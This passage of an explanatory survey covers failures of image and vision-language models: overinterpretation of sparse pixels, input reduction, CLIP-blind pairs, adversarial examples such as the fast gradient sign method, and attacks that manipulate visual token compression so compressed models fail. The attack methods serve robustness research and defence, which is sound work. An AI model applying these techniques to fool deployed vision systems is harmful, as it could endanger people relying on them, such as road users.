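| ResNet20 trained on the same kind of subset | – | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| People | about 94% | 19.2% | – |

On average, the networks trained on whole pictures were slightly more confident about the 51 chosen pixels than about the whole picture. Only four people took part in the comparison, each judging 100 pictures, but their accuracy was 19.2%, far below that of any network in the study. Guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network confidently assigns a class based on pixels that mean nothing to people.

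The pattern also appeared on ImageNet, where the Inception v3 classifier needed an average of 9% of a picture to reach 90% confidence. The pixels often lay near the border or in the background. In examples of a traffic light and a street sign, they were in the sky. MIT's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* suggests applying the method to a car's stop-sign detector. If a tree branch alone were enough for the detector to report a stop sign, the car might stop in the wrong place.

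The program selects pixels that keep a particular network's confidence high, so it is not surprising that the network recognises them. The selection was specific to that network. A ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of the subsets chosen for it, but a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8% of them.

To address the objection that the networks were overconfident, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the subsets alone. These reached 92.5% accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way, and the researchers conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns that generalise. However, they had chosen the pixels using a network that had already classified each picture. The positions of 51 pixels among 1,024 can encode almost 290 bits, and identifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3, so the new networks may have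 learned partly from the pixels' positions, not just their colours. The random subsets do not have this problem, and networks trained on them still reached 50%. Small parts of a picture therefore carry useful information, but probably less than the 92.5% result suggests.

### Deleting words from a question

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* applies a similar test to language, under the name input reduction. It defines the importance of a word as the confidence lost without it:

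importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

Here x is the question, y is the model's original answer and f is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The program deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others and repeats this as long as the answer stays the same. A refined version tries up to five deletions at each step to find shorter questions.

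In one example, a model read a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. The program cut the question down to the single word "did". The model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose to 0.91.

Across three tasks, reduced inputs averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. In one task, which asked questions about pictures, only the questions were reduced. People's accuracy fell from 76% with the full questions to 41% with the reduced ones, while the model's answers stayed the same by design. The researchers then trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced questions. The picture model's accuracy barely changed, but its questions could now be reduced only to an average of 2.9 words, up from 2.3, and people's accuracy on the new reduced questions rose to 52%.

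An obvious objection to both tests is that people don't ask one-word questions like "did" or take photographs of 51 scattered pixels, so the models never learned how to handle such inputs. A classifier without a "cannot tell" option also has to spread its probability over the available labels, so one of them must rank highest. The 2018 paper largely accepts this point. It compares the reduced questions to rubbish examples, which are inputs that a person would assign to no class but that a model classifies confidently.

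The tests therefore show that high confidence is poor evidence that a model had the information a person would need. They do not show that the model relied only on those words or pixels when it had the full input. The digit experiment with the missing pixel is better evidence of a practical fault, because its test pictures were ordinary handwritten digits and the networks misread most of them. Behaviour on reduced inputs can still matter on the road, because mud or glare can hide much of a camera image and a classifier that stays confident gives no warning of this.

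### Pairs of pictures that CLIP encodes almost alike

Vision-language models can give much richer answers than "disc" or "square", but many of them rely on an image encoder whose training left similar gaps. OpenAI released the most influential of these encoders, CLIP, in 2021. It was trained to match each picture to its own caption rather than to the captions of other pictures. A caption such as "a dog on the grass" does not record which way the dog is facing. Unless other captions mention direction, this training does little to make CLIP encode it.

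Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for the resulting blind spots by comparing CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder that learned from pictures without captions. In each encoder, they measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for two pictures, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. They called a pair CLIP-blind if its similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They selected 150 such pairs and wrote a question about a visible difference in each, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model scored a point only if it answered correctly for both pictures.

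People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Random guessing would get both pictures right in 25% of pairs, and every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored lower than that. A model that cannot detect the difference between the pictures would be expected to score below guessing, because it gives the same answer for both when the correct answers differ, so it always gets one wrong. GPT-4V, then among the most capable models, still scored more than 50 percentage points lower than people.

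The group sorted the differences into nine types, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested ten CLIP-style encoders. Larger encoders and more training data helped with only two types, colour and the state of an object. The smallest encoder matched 19.3% of pairs to the right descriptions, and the largest, with almost 12 times as many weights, matched 33.3%. Adding features from DINOv2 made a vision-language model better at seeing details but worse at following instructions.

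Two vectors with a similarity of 0.95 still differ, so a CLIP-blind pair is not strictly a collision, and a later stage could in principle learn to use the small difference. Tong and colleagues also chose the pairs because CLIP had trouble with them, so the scores don't measure how common such pairs are. The results are from an early generation of models, but the weakness has continued to appear in later tests.

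### Basic perception in 2026

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 388 questions that require little language or knowledge, such as finding the odd one out or following a tangled line. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults. In a smaller pilot study, it was about 20% behind six-year-olds. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives overall scores for the other models, which the table combines with scores on four of the 22 question types.

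| Task | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% | 94.1% |
| Find the different one | 56.3% | 9.4% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Find two that are the same | 14.7% | 8.8% | 5.9% | 80% |
| Count identical patterns | 61.4% | 25.7% | 6.7% | 92.7% |
| Connect the lines | 13.2% | 31.6% | 8.8% | 89.5% |

All three companies have released newer models since the paper appeared in January 2026, so the current gap may be smaller. The scores also varied widely by task. Gemini got only 13.2% of the "Connect the lines" questions right but, according to The Decoder, scored 83.3% on another task that involved tracing lines through intersections.

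The benchmark scores only final answers, so it cannot show whether a model's encoder lost a detail or a later stage failed to use it. Earlier experiments on other vision-language models found usable visual evidence in intermediate layers that hardly affected the answer, and the same may be true of some failures on this benchmark. Having to answer in words may also make the questions harder. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of them so that image generators could draw the answer, for example by tracing a path through a maze. The results were promising for following lines and spotting small differences, but the generators were still unreliable.

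Harder tests also contain shortcuts, so high scores on them do not contradict these results. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, but Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that a model could answer 42.9% of MMMU's questions without seeing the images.

*KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with children aged six and seven on ten kinds of visual task. Basic perception did not improve steadily with model size. Models also often reported details that were biologically correct but absent from the picture. A model that relies on learned facts about an animal will usually be right about ordinary photographs, just as the colour rule is right about every red disc and blue square, but it will be wrong when the animal is unusual.

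## Small input changes that alter the output

Over-sensitivity is the opposite of over-invariance. An over-sensitive system changes its answer although nothing that matters in the input has changed. The best-known examples are adversarial inputs, which people design to cause recognition errors. In the standard demonstration, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after changes too faint for a person to notice. Information loss is not an obvious cause of such an error, because the panda is still plainly visible.

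### The fast gradient sign method

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker who knows the weights can leave them alone and adjust the pixels instead, to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

In this formula, x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises, and "sign" reduces each entry to +1 or −1. Every pixel value therefore changes by the same amount, ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make. The altered picture is x + η.

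One network misread 89.4% of altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, when each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. For ImageNet photographs, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of 63–69% for limits between 2 and 32 brightness levels out of 255. Most later attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient at each step and brings any pixel value that has moved beyond the limit back within it.

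### Many small effects in one sum

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the attack with a classifier that only multiplies and adds. Its score for a picture is w·x, each input times its weight, summed. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the attack shifts the score by

ε × m × n

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. The smallest change that an 8-bit picture can record is 1/255 per input. If the average weight is 0.01, an attack that changes every input by this amount can shift the classifier's score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In a two-class classifier that converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, a score of 3 means 95% confidence in the right answer. The attack lowers that score to −2.9 and the confidence to 5%.

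Random changes of the same size have almost no effect because most of them cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, random signs typically shift the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than the attack does. A classifier can therefore pass many tests with random noise and still fail immediately against an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that a network trained on digits with random noise misread 86.2% of attacked digits, whereas one trained on attacked digits misread 17.9%.

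The attack leaves the evidence for the correct label in the image, where a person can still recognize it, but the classifier misinterprets it. If anything, the classifier has discarded too little of the input. Goodfellow and colleagues note that 8-bit files already discard differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to changes below that precision.

Their explanation assumes that a deep network behaves much like a weighted sum of the pixels near any given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. A network built from ReLUs divides the space of possible pictures into regions, and within each region its output is exactly such a sum. The original picture and its attacked version lay in different regions, and the network was markedly less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. The paper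 concludes that the assumption is false. That may be too strong, since a path can cross many regions whose weights are similar. But the ImageNet figures also fit the assumption poorly, because if scores moved in proportion to the size of the change allowed, a limit 16 times as large should have done far more damage. Treating the network as a sum explains how tiny changes can alter the output, but not why training produces weights that allow this.

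### Patterns that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the cause is non-robust features, which are faint patterns in photographs that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. As with colour in the example of the red discs, training gives a network no reason to prefer the patterns people use.

In one experiment, researchers altered pictures until a network misclassified them, then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. For example, they might alter a picture of a dog until the network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". The resulting collection looks mislabelled to a person, yet new networks trained on it did well on ordinary, unaltered pictures. The alterations must therefore have contained useful information about the classes, such as what distinguishes cats,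 rather than meaningless noise.

This is good evidence that some adversarial changes carry real statistical information, but not that all of them do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes a second kind, "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the patterns were useful in general, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

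### Distance in many dimensions

A third explanation is that mistakes are always close by when a picture has many pixels. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface of a globe, in a single round patch. Measured along the surface, a typical point is about 1.4 times the globe's radius from the patch. On a sphere in 150,528 dimensions, a typical point is only about 0.006 times the sphere's radius from a patch covering the same share of the surface. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a round patch leaves more of the sphere far away than any other shape of the same size, so changing the patch's shape would not move it farther from a typical point.

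Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a limit of this kind for a synthetic data set. For any classifier, the limit ties the error rate to the average distance from an input to the nearest mistake, and the networks they trained came close to it. Unlike that data, real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats such theorems as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robust recognition of real images is impossible. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, offer a version closer to practice. If photographs occupy a thin, low-dimensional surface within the space of all pixel grids, a network can classify everything on that surface correctly and still be wrong just beside it, and a great many directions lead off the surface.

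Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the space of possible images a class takes up. They adjusted random noise until a network assigned it to a class with more than 90% confidence. After repeating this many times, they counted the independent directions in which the results varied. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 values. The pictures an ordinary network accepted as one class varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10. The image encoder CLIP matched as large a set of pictures to a string of gibberish as to "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better accepted a smaller set of pictures for each class.

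This connects over-sensitivity with over-invariance. A network that classifies an enormous range of static as "cat" has a "cat" region close to every image of a dog. But if a tiny adjustment turns any noise into a "cat", the samples keep nearly all the variety of the noise they started from, so a high count partly restates the vulnerability it is supposed to explain. The study also compares everything a network classifies as "cat" with natural photographs only, although people would still recognise a cat under a good deal of static.

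### Too many features in too few dimensions

The explanation with the closest link to compression came from Elhage and colleagues in 2022. A layer often represents more features than it has numbers. It can do this by giving each feature a direction rather than a number of its own, but more than d directions cannot all be at right angles in d dimensions. Researchers call this packing superposition, and the resulting overlap between features interference. Reading feature j from a layer's output h gives

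vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ)

where aⱼ is the true strength of feature j, vⱼ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features.

Suppose a "bus" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features. In an ordinary picture, perhaps one of those is fully active, which adds 0.1 to the reading for "bus". The network can learn a threshold that ignores this amount. An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of 0.1 each adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the network detects a bus at full strength when the picture contains none.

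Packing can also cause true collisions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of three features stored as arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane. The arrows add up to zero, so a picture with all three features at equal strength gets the same code as a picture with none, and no later stage can distinguish the two pictures. The collision will go unnoticed if the three features never occur together in ordinary pictures.

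Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that had to squeeze 100 features into 20 numbers and then restore them. Making each feature rarer led the networks to store more of them, and vulnerability to attacks rose closely with the number stored, apart from a dip when pairs of features shared opposite ends of one direction. Training the toy networks to resist attacks made them pack fewer features together. Nobody can yet directly set the amount of packing in a real classifier, ResNet18, so Gorton and Lewis judged it indirectly by how well a second network could rewrite the classifier's features as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. The rewriting worked better for classifiers trained to resist attacks, which suggests that they pack fewer features together.

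Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran a stricter test using a toy task in which the correct class was always computable. They could therefore check that an attack had fooled the network without changing the correct class. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, but attacks did succeed when it had fewer dimensions. Attacks on these compressed networks also pointed in almost exactly the direction the study's formula predicted. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the toy network was linear, and in a linear network the formula is nearly the same as the gradient that the attack follows.

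The toy networks may also explain why an attack made for one network often fools another. Attacks transferred in 5% of cases when the input features were independent, but in 98% when correlations in the data had led the networks to the same arrangement of directions.

The group then trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and forced the final features through a narrow layer. For each successful attack, they measured how far the altered pixels shifted the scores of the eight classes not involved in the attack, and compared this with the shift predicted from the overlaps between class directions.

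| Width of the narrow layer | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of prediction and attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Under heavy compression, overlap between features predicts the attack very well. With ten dimensions for ten classes, it predicts little, yet ordinary classifiers are still easy to fool. One that Salvatore and colleagues studied classified 94.8% of unaltered pictures correctly but none under attack. Interference in the final layer cannot explain most of that drop. Interference in earlier layers, where researchers do not know the features in advance, may explain more. A common training penalty that keeps weights small can also squeeze a network's features into fewer dimensions, even without a narrow layer. When the group strengthened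 this penalty, the correlation between overlap and the attack rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that training against attacks does not always reduce packing. The effect depended on how demanding the task was relative to the network's capacity, and on simple tasks the number of features could grow. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that this training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack. If so, less packing could be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause, and the ResNet18 result would not show that interference made the original network vulnerable.

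The toy experiments show that information loss can cause over-sensitivity, because removing the compression removed the attacks. The evidence for this is fair in image networks with an artificial bottleneck and weak in ordinary ones. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that interference is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. The four explanations are compatible, since faint predictive patterns could be among the features that a network packs together, and an attacker would activate them through the summed effect of small changes to many pixels.

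### When stability becomes blindness

An obvious remedy is to train a network to give the same answer for every picture within the budget. This works only if no picture within the budget deserves a different answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed what happens when one does. Their definition of the smallest change that alters the true class of a picture x is

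ε*(x) = min ‖Δ‖ such that people would give x + Δ a different label

where ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change Δ. If the budget is smaller than ε*, harmless changes just outside it may still fool the network. If it is larger, the network must give the same answer to two pictures that people would label differently. No budget avoids both errors unless the measure of size agrees with human judgement, and the paper proves that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the recognition task itself.

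The usual measures of change agree badly with human judgement on small objects, such as the 10 × 20 pixel pedestrian in the earlier example. One of them, the L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the pedestrian differs from the background by half the brightness range, erasing the figure has about the same L2 norm as shifting every value in the frame by 1.25 levels out of 255, a shift nobody would see.

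Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, the only dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes. A program took 100 test digits and moved each towards the most similar training digit of another class, without exceeding the budget. The group also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With a budget of 0.4, 37% of the program's alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

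The table shows how often classifiers agreed with the new human labels on the program's successful digits.

| Classifier | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against changes of up to 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, another defence | 0% | 8% |

Each column is based on only a few dozen digits, but the direction of the results is consistent. The defended classifiers continued to output the original digit's label after the image no longer showed that digit.

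The most telling case was a network whose designers had proved that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter a correct answer. The proof held, and the network gave the original label to 96% of the program's 100 altered digits. But it matched the labels people now gave those digits only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%), and only 12% of the time for the handmade digits, about the rate expected from guessing. The changes covered by the guarantee included some that turned one digit into another, so it certified the same answer for both.

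A budget of 0.4 is large enough for an attacker to fade black ink and darken white paper until only a fifth of the contrast remains. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square. Tests on colour pictures usually allow 8/255, or about 0.03, where the conflict is less severe, but it persists at moderate budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 32/255 turned CIFAR-10 pictures of one class into convincing pictures of another. On MNIST, even training against budgets below 0.1 left networks less sensitive to real changes than undefended networks.

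These results are compatible with the finding of Feather and colleagues that training against attacks makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognise, because the two studies measure different things and a network can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. Metamers match a network's internal features and can lie any distance from the original picture, while Tramèr and colleagues looked only at the network's final answers for changes within a budget.

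### Adversarial pictures shown to people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether image changes designed to fool machines also affect human vision. They gave each of ten networks a first layer that blurred the picture away from the centre, as the eye does, and then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. Next, 38 people had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", for each picture they saw. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns.

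People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on pictures with the same changes added upside down. The difference was highly significant for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). In another test, neither label was right, so people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". For all three pairs, they chose the target label more often than the 50% expected by chance, so the changes did more than make pictures harder to see.

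Significance levels do not measure the size of an effect. In the paper's most striking example, 4 of 6 people called a spider a snake after the picture was altered, compared with 1 of 4 before, but these groups are far too small to measure an effect reliably. The changes were also visible, at 32 levels out of 255, and people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object. Some changes broke up edges or added new ones, which a viewer with a fifteenth of a second might reasonably count as evidence about what the object was.

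*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes a later Google DeepMind study that used much fainter changes and no time pressure. The researchers showed people two versions of a picture, such as a vase of flowers altered towards "cat" in one and "truck" in the other, and asked which looked more like a cat. People felt they were choosing at random, yet they picked the "cat" version more than half the time, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels. Elsayed and Mozer call the effect subtle and report it as "reliably above chance", without giving a percentage. The result resembles the finding that people who deny seeing an unexpected object can still guess its features better than chance.

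Both studies suggest that human vision responds, though weakly, to some of the patterns that networks rely on heavily. This supports the view that these patterns are less foreign to people than they first seemed. Neither study shows that a person looking normally would mistake a vase for a cat.

### Measured robustness in 2026

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which a set of strong attacks finds no successful change within the budget. This figure is an upper limit on the network's true robustness, because a better attack may exist. On the standard test, which uses CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, ordinary networks score about 0%. Among the networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined in March 2026, one published in 2023 reached 71.07%, helped by training against attacks. It still failed on 29% of the pictures,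 even though they are very small and have only ten possible labels. Salvatore and colleagues judge that networks remain far less robust than human vision after more than a decade of work.

Even the most robust networks in the group's comparison assigned to each class pictures that varied in about 250 independent directions, compared with about 10 for photographs. For a few classes, pictures generated from noise using these networks began to look like a horse or a deer. The robustness score excludes changes larger than a set size limit, such as markings on a stop sign that can make a classifier label it as a speed limit sign.

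## Dropping image tokens to save computation

An attacker who alters a picture usually tries to change the network's answer. In a vision-language model, the attacker can instead target token compression, an earlier step that removes or merges some of the visual tokens that represent the picture. Unlike resizing, which shrinks every part of a picture by the same rule, token compression selects by content, so a small change to the picture can alter which parts the model keeps.

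### The cost of a long input

A vision-language model turns a picture into visual tokens, adds the tokens of the question and passes the whole sequence to a language model. In each layer, tokens collect information from one another through self-attention. Token i produces a list of numbers called a query, qᵢ, and token j produces a key, kⱼ. The weight that i gives to j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

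where d is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all the tokens m that i can draw on. The weights for each i add up to 1. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sequence length, so doubling the sequence quadruples this part of the work.

Visual tokens make up around 80% of the input in common tasks, according to *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also mentions a video model that turns 128 frames into more than 18,000 tokens. LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in many compression studies, turns one picture into 576 tokens. If those are 80% of the input, the text adds 144, and the 720 tokens form 518,400 pairs. Keeping a fifth of the visual tokens leaves about 260 tokens in total and 67,600 pairs, about an eighth as many. The overall saving is smaller because the rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

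Dropping tokens often does little harm, since neighbouring patches resemble each other and most questions concern a small part of the picture.

### Score, rank, keep the top K

FastV, a compressor from 2024, works inside the language model, after the second layer. It scores each visual token by the attention weight that the last text token gives it. It keeps the K tokens with the highest scores and deletes the others, so the remaining layers process a shorter sequence. Some compressors repeat this at later layers and keep fewer tokens each time. Others, including VisionZip and PruMerge, score the tokens by attention inside the image encoder, before the language model has processed the question. They merge many of the low-ranked tokens instead of deleting them.

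Suppose six tokens represent a street, the question is whether the car may drive on, and K is 3.

| Token | Score | Rank | Score after a slight change | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Parked car | 0.21 | 2 | 0.21 | 2 |
| Pedestrian | 0.17 | 3 | 0.16 | 4 |
| Shop front | 0.16 | 4 | 0.17 | 3 |
| Tree | 0.12 | 5 | 0.12 | 5 |
| Sky | 0.10 | 6 | 0.10 | 6 |

Two scores have moved by 0.01, and the compressor now deletes the pedestrian and keeps the shop front. The same change would barely affect a model that kept all six tokens, and a later layer could still give the pedestrian more weight. In the compressed model, the ranking is over-sensitive to small changes, and no later layer can use the token it deletes. People also attend to only part of a scene, but they can look again. In a real model, traces of the pedestrian may survive in other tokens, because earlier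 layers mix information between patches.

### How noise changes the ranking

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to pictures from POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, and compared models with and without token compression. Noise lowered accuracy more when the models kept fewer tokens. With noise of up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.5% with all its tokens, and from 88.4% to 79.1% with a fifth of them.

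Noise could cause the extra loss by changing which tokens the compressor keeps or by damaging their content. To separate the two effects, the group gave the model a noisy picture but made the compressor use the token ranking from the clean version. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, bringing it close to its level on clean pictures. The noise had evidently done most of its harm by changing the ranking, and had left the content usable.

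The group then built an attack on the ranking. It alters only those parts of a picture that normally get low scores, with the aim of lifting them above the important parts and removing any useful content from them. The full model still has the important tokens, and its later layers can return to them. To measure the difference, the paper defines a compression sensitivity gap:

gap = (full accuracy under attack / full accuracy before) − (compressed accuracy under attack / compressed accuracy before)

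On POPE, the attack lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 97.8% to 92.0% with all image tokens, and from 88.4% to 36.3% with a fifth of them. The model was left with 94% of its original accuracy in the first case and 41% in the second, a gap of 53 percentage points. The gap averaged 47.61 points over 27 combinations of model, compressor and test set.

The paper compares this with 2.36% for "baseline attacks", but that figure is the average for random noise alone. It came mostly from POPE, where noise produced an average gap of 5.5 points, compared with less than 1 point on each of the other two test sets. The noise experiment therefore shows the effect where it is strongest. The other baseline, an ordinary attack on the full model's answer, usually hurt the full model more than the compressed one, producing a negative gap.

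A second version of the attack does not need access to the target model. It adds a border around the picture and raises the border's ranking, which produced an average gap of 29.97 points in tests on POPE. The border takes up about 30% of the patches and the attacker can change it without limit, so a person would see it but might mistake it for an ordinary margin.

The paper's opening figure shows an illustrative example in which a driving system answers safely with all its tokens but gives an unsafe "Yes" after compression, which leads to a crash. The experiments used general questions about pictures and did not include a road test.

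### Failures that only compression causes

The sensitivity gap compares averages, so it cannot show which individual failures compression caused. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) compares the full and compressed versions of a model picture by picture. It defines a failure as compression-specific when both versions answer correctly before the attack but only the full model does afterwards. The failure rate is the share of such cases among the pictures that both versions got right before the attack.

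They first checked whether the choice of tokens causes these failures. Using an existing attack, they altered pictures until the compressed LLaVA first failed while the full model still answered correctly. They then replaced 7.5% of the tokens that VisionZip had kept individually with tokens it had not (12 of 162 at the largest size and 2 of 27 at the smallest), and changed nothing else. Well-chosen replacements corrected 42.0% of the failures, and random ones corrected 17.4%.

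The number of tokens was equal in both cases, so the difference shows that it matters which tokens are kept. But the researchers used the correct answer to choose the tokens, so the method helps diagnose the failures, but a deployed model could not use it to repair them. More than half of the failures also remained. Restoring omitted tokens tended to help more when the attack had changed their content less. This may be why restoring the ranking worked so much better in the January experiment, where random noise had left the content mostly intact.

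Li and colleagues based their own attack on this finding. It pushes important tokens down the ranking and unimportant ones up, while keeping the content of the displaced tokens nearly unchanged so that the full model can still use them. The attacker needs access to the image encoder, but not to the language model, the question or the compressor. They used each altered picture with four compressors and four values of K.

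On LLaVA, the rate of compression-specific failures was 20.35%. The attack made the full model fail on 6.92% of the pictures for which it had previously answered correctly. Both figures are averages over the four compressors and three test sets.

| Visual tokens kept | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Compression-specific failures under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 576 (all) | 74.7% | – |
| 192 | 70.4% | 12.04% |
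| 128 | 69.1% | 16.45% |
| 64 | 66.6% | 24.13% |
| 32 | 62.5% | 28.78% |

Failures more than doubled as the number of tokens fell from 192 to 32. The mean failure rate was 31.96% for PruMerge and 15–18% for the other three compressors. When the group removed the part of the attack that targets the ranking, the failure rate with VisionZip fell from 18.22% to 3.68%, so most of those failures depended on targeting the ranking and not just on making small changes to the pixels.

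The middle column shows that compression lowers accuracy even without an attacker. The loss depends heavily on the task, since a few tokens can be enough to detect a sign but far too few to read it. When VisionZip cut the input of a newer model, Qwen3-VL, to 96 tokens, accuracy on POPE hardly moved, from 86.3% to 86.1%. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in pictures, it fell from 88.6% to 46.7%.

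### Why measurements of the same attack disagree

Li and colleagues also ran the January attack on LLaVA and measured a mean failure rate of 3.24%, far below the gap of 47.61 points in the original paper. A third study, *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), measured 15.7%.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
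|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a pixel value | 32/255 | 4/255 | 2/255 |
| Questions | Only those that need the picture | Random sample | Only those that need the picture |
| Where compression happens | Inside the language model | Mostly before it | Before it |
| Measure | Gap between average accuracies | Share of individual failures | Share of individual failures |
| Result for the January attack | 47.61 points | 3.24% | 15.7% |

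The difference between the measures cannot explain the drop. Among pictures that both versions answered correctly before an attack, the sensitivity gap equals the share on which only the compressed version fails, minus the share on which only the full version fails. The gap on those pictures therefore cannot exceed the failure rate.

The choice of compressors explains less of the difference between the two studies' results than one might expect. The January attack targets methods that use the question to score tokens inside the language model, and three of the four compressors in the September study work before that point. But the fourth was FastV, which both groups tested, and its failure rate in the September study was also about 3%.

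The attacker's level of access is a more plausible factor. The January attack is designed for an attacker who has full knowledge of the model and the compressor's settings. Li and colleagues gave it access to the language model and the question, which is more than they gave their own attack, but they reused each altered picture for every compressor and every K. Reusing pictures weakens an attack that is tailored to known settings. The loss may be modest, because in the original tests an attack aimed at the wrong layer still produced a gap of 41 points.

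The remaining differences are the size of the change, which was eight times as large in the January paper, and the choice of questions. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered differently without the picture. A random sample also contains questions that a model can answer from general knowledge or by a lucky guess, and deleting tokens cannot harm those answers much. The third study supports this explanation. It allowed even smaller changes than Li and colleagues did, but kept only questions that needed the picture, and its failure rate was almost five times as high. It also chose K differently, so the comparison is not exact.

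The failure rate also depends on the model. On Qwen3-VL, the January attack caused failures in 31–42% of TextVQA cases, depending on the compressor. The 3.24% therefore applies only to one older model under one set of conditions, just as the 47.61 points apply only to large changes to selected questions. Both later papers propose rival attacks, so neither is a neutral source, and they share five authors.

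### Defences that steady the ranking

Li and colleagues found a weakness in their own attack. When they shifted a picture by 7 pixels, half the width of a patch, the important tokens of a clean picture tended to stay near the top of the ranking, but most of the tokens promoted by the attack did not. With K set to 32, 88% of the promoted tokens ranked in the top K in only one of four slightly shifted views.

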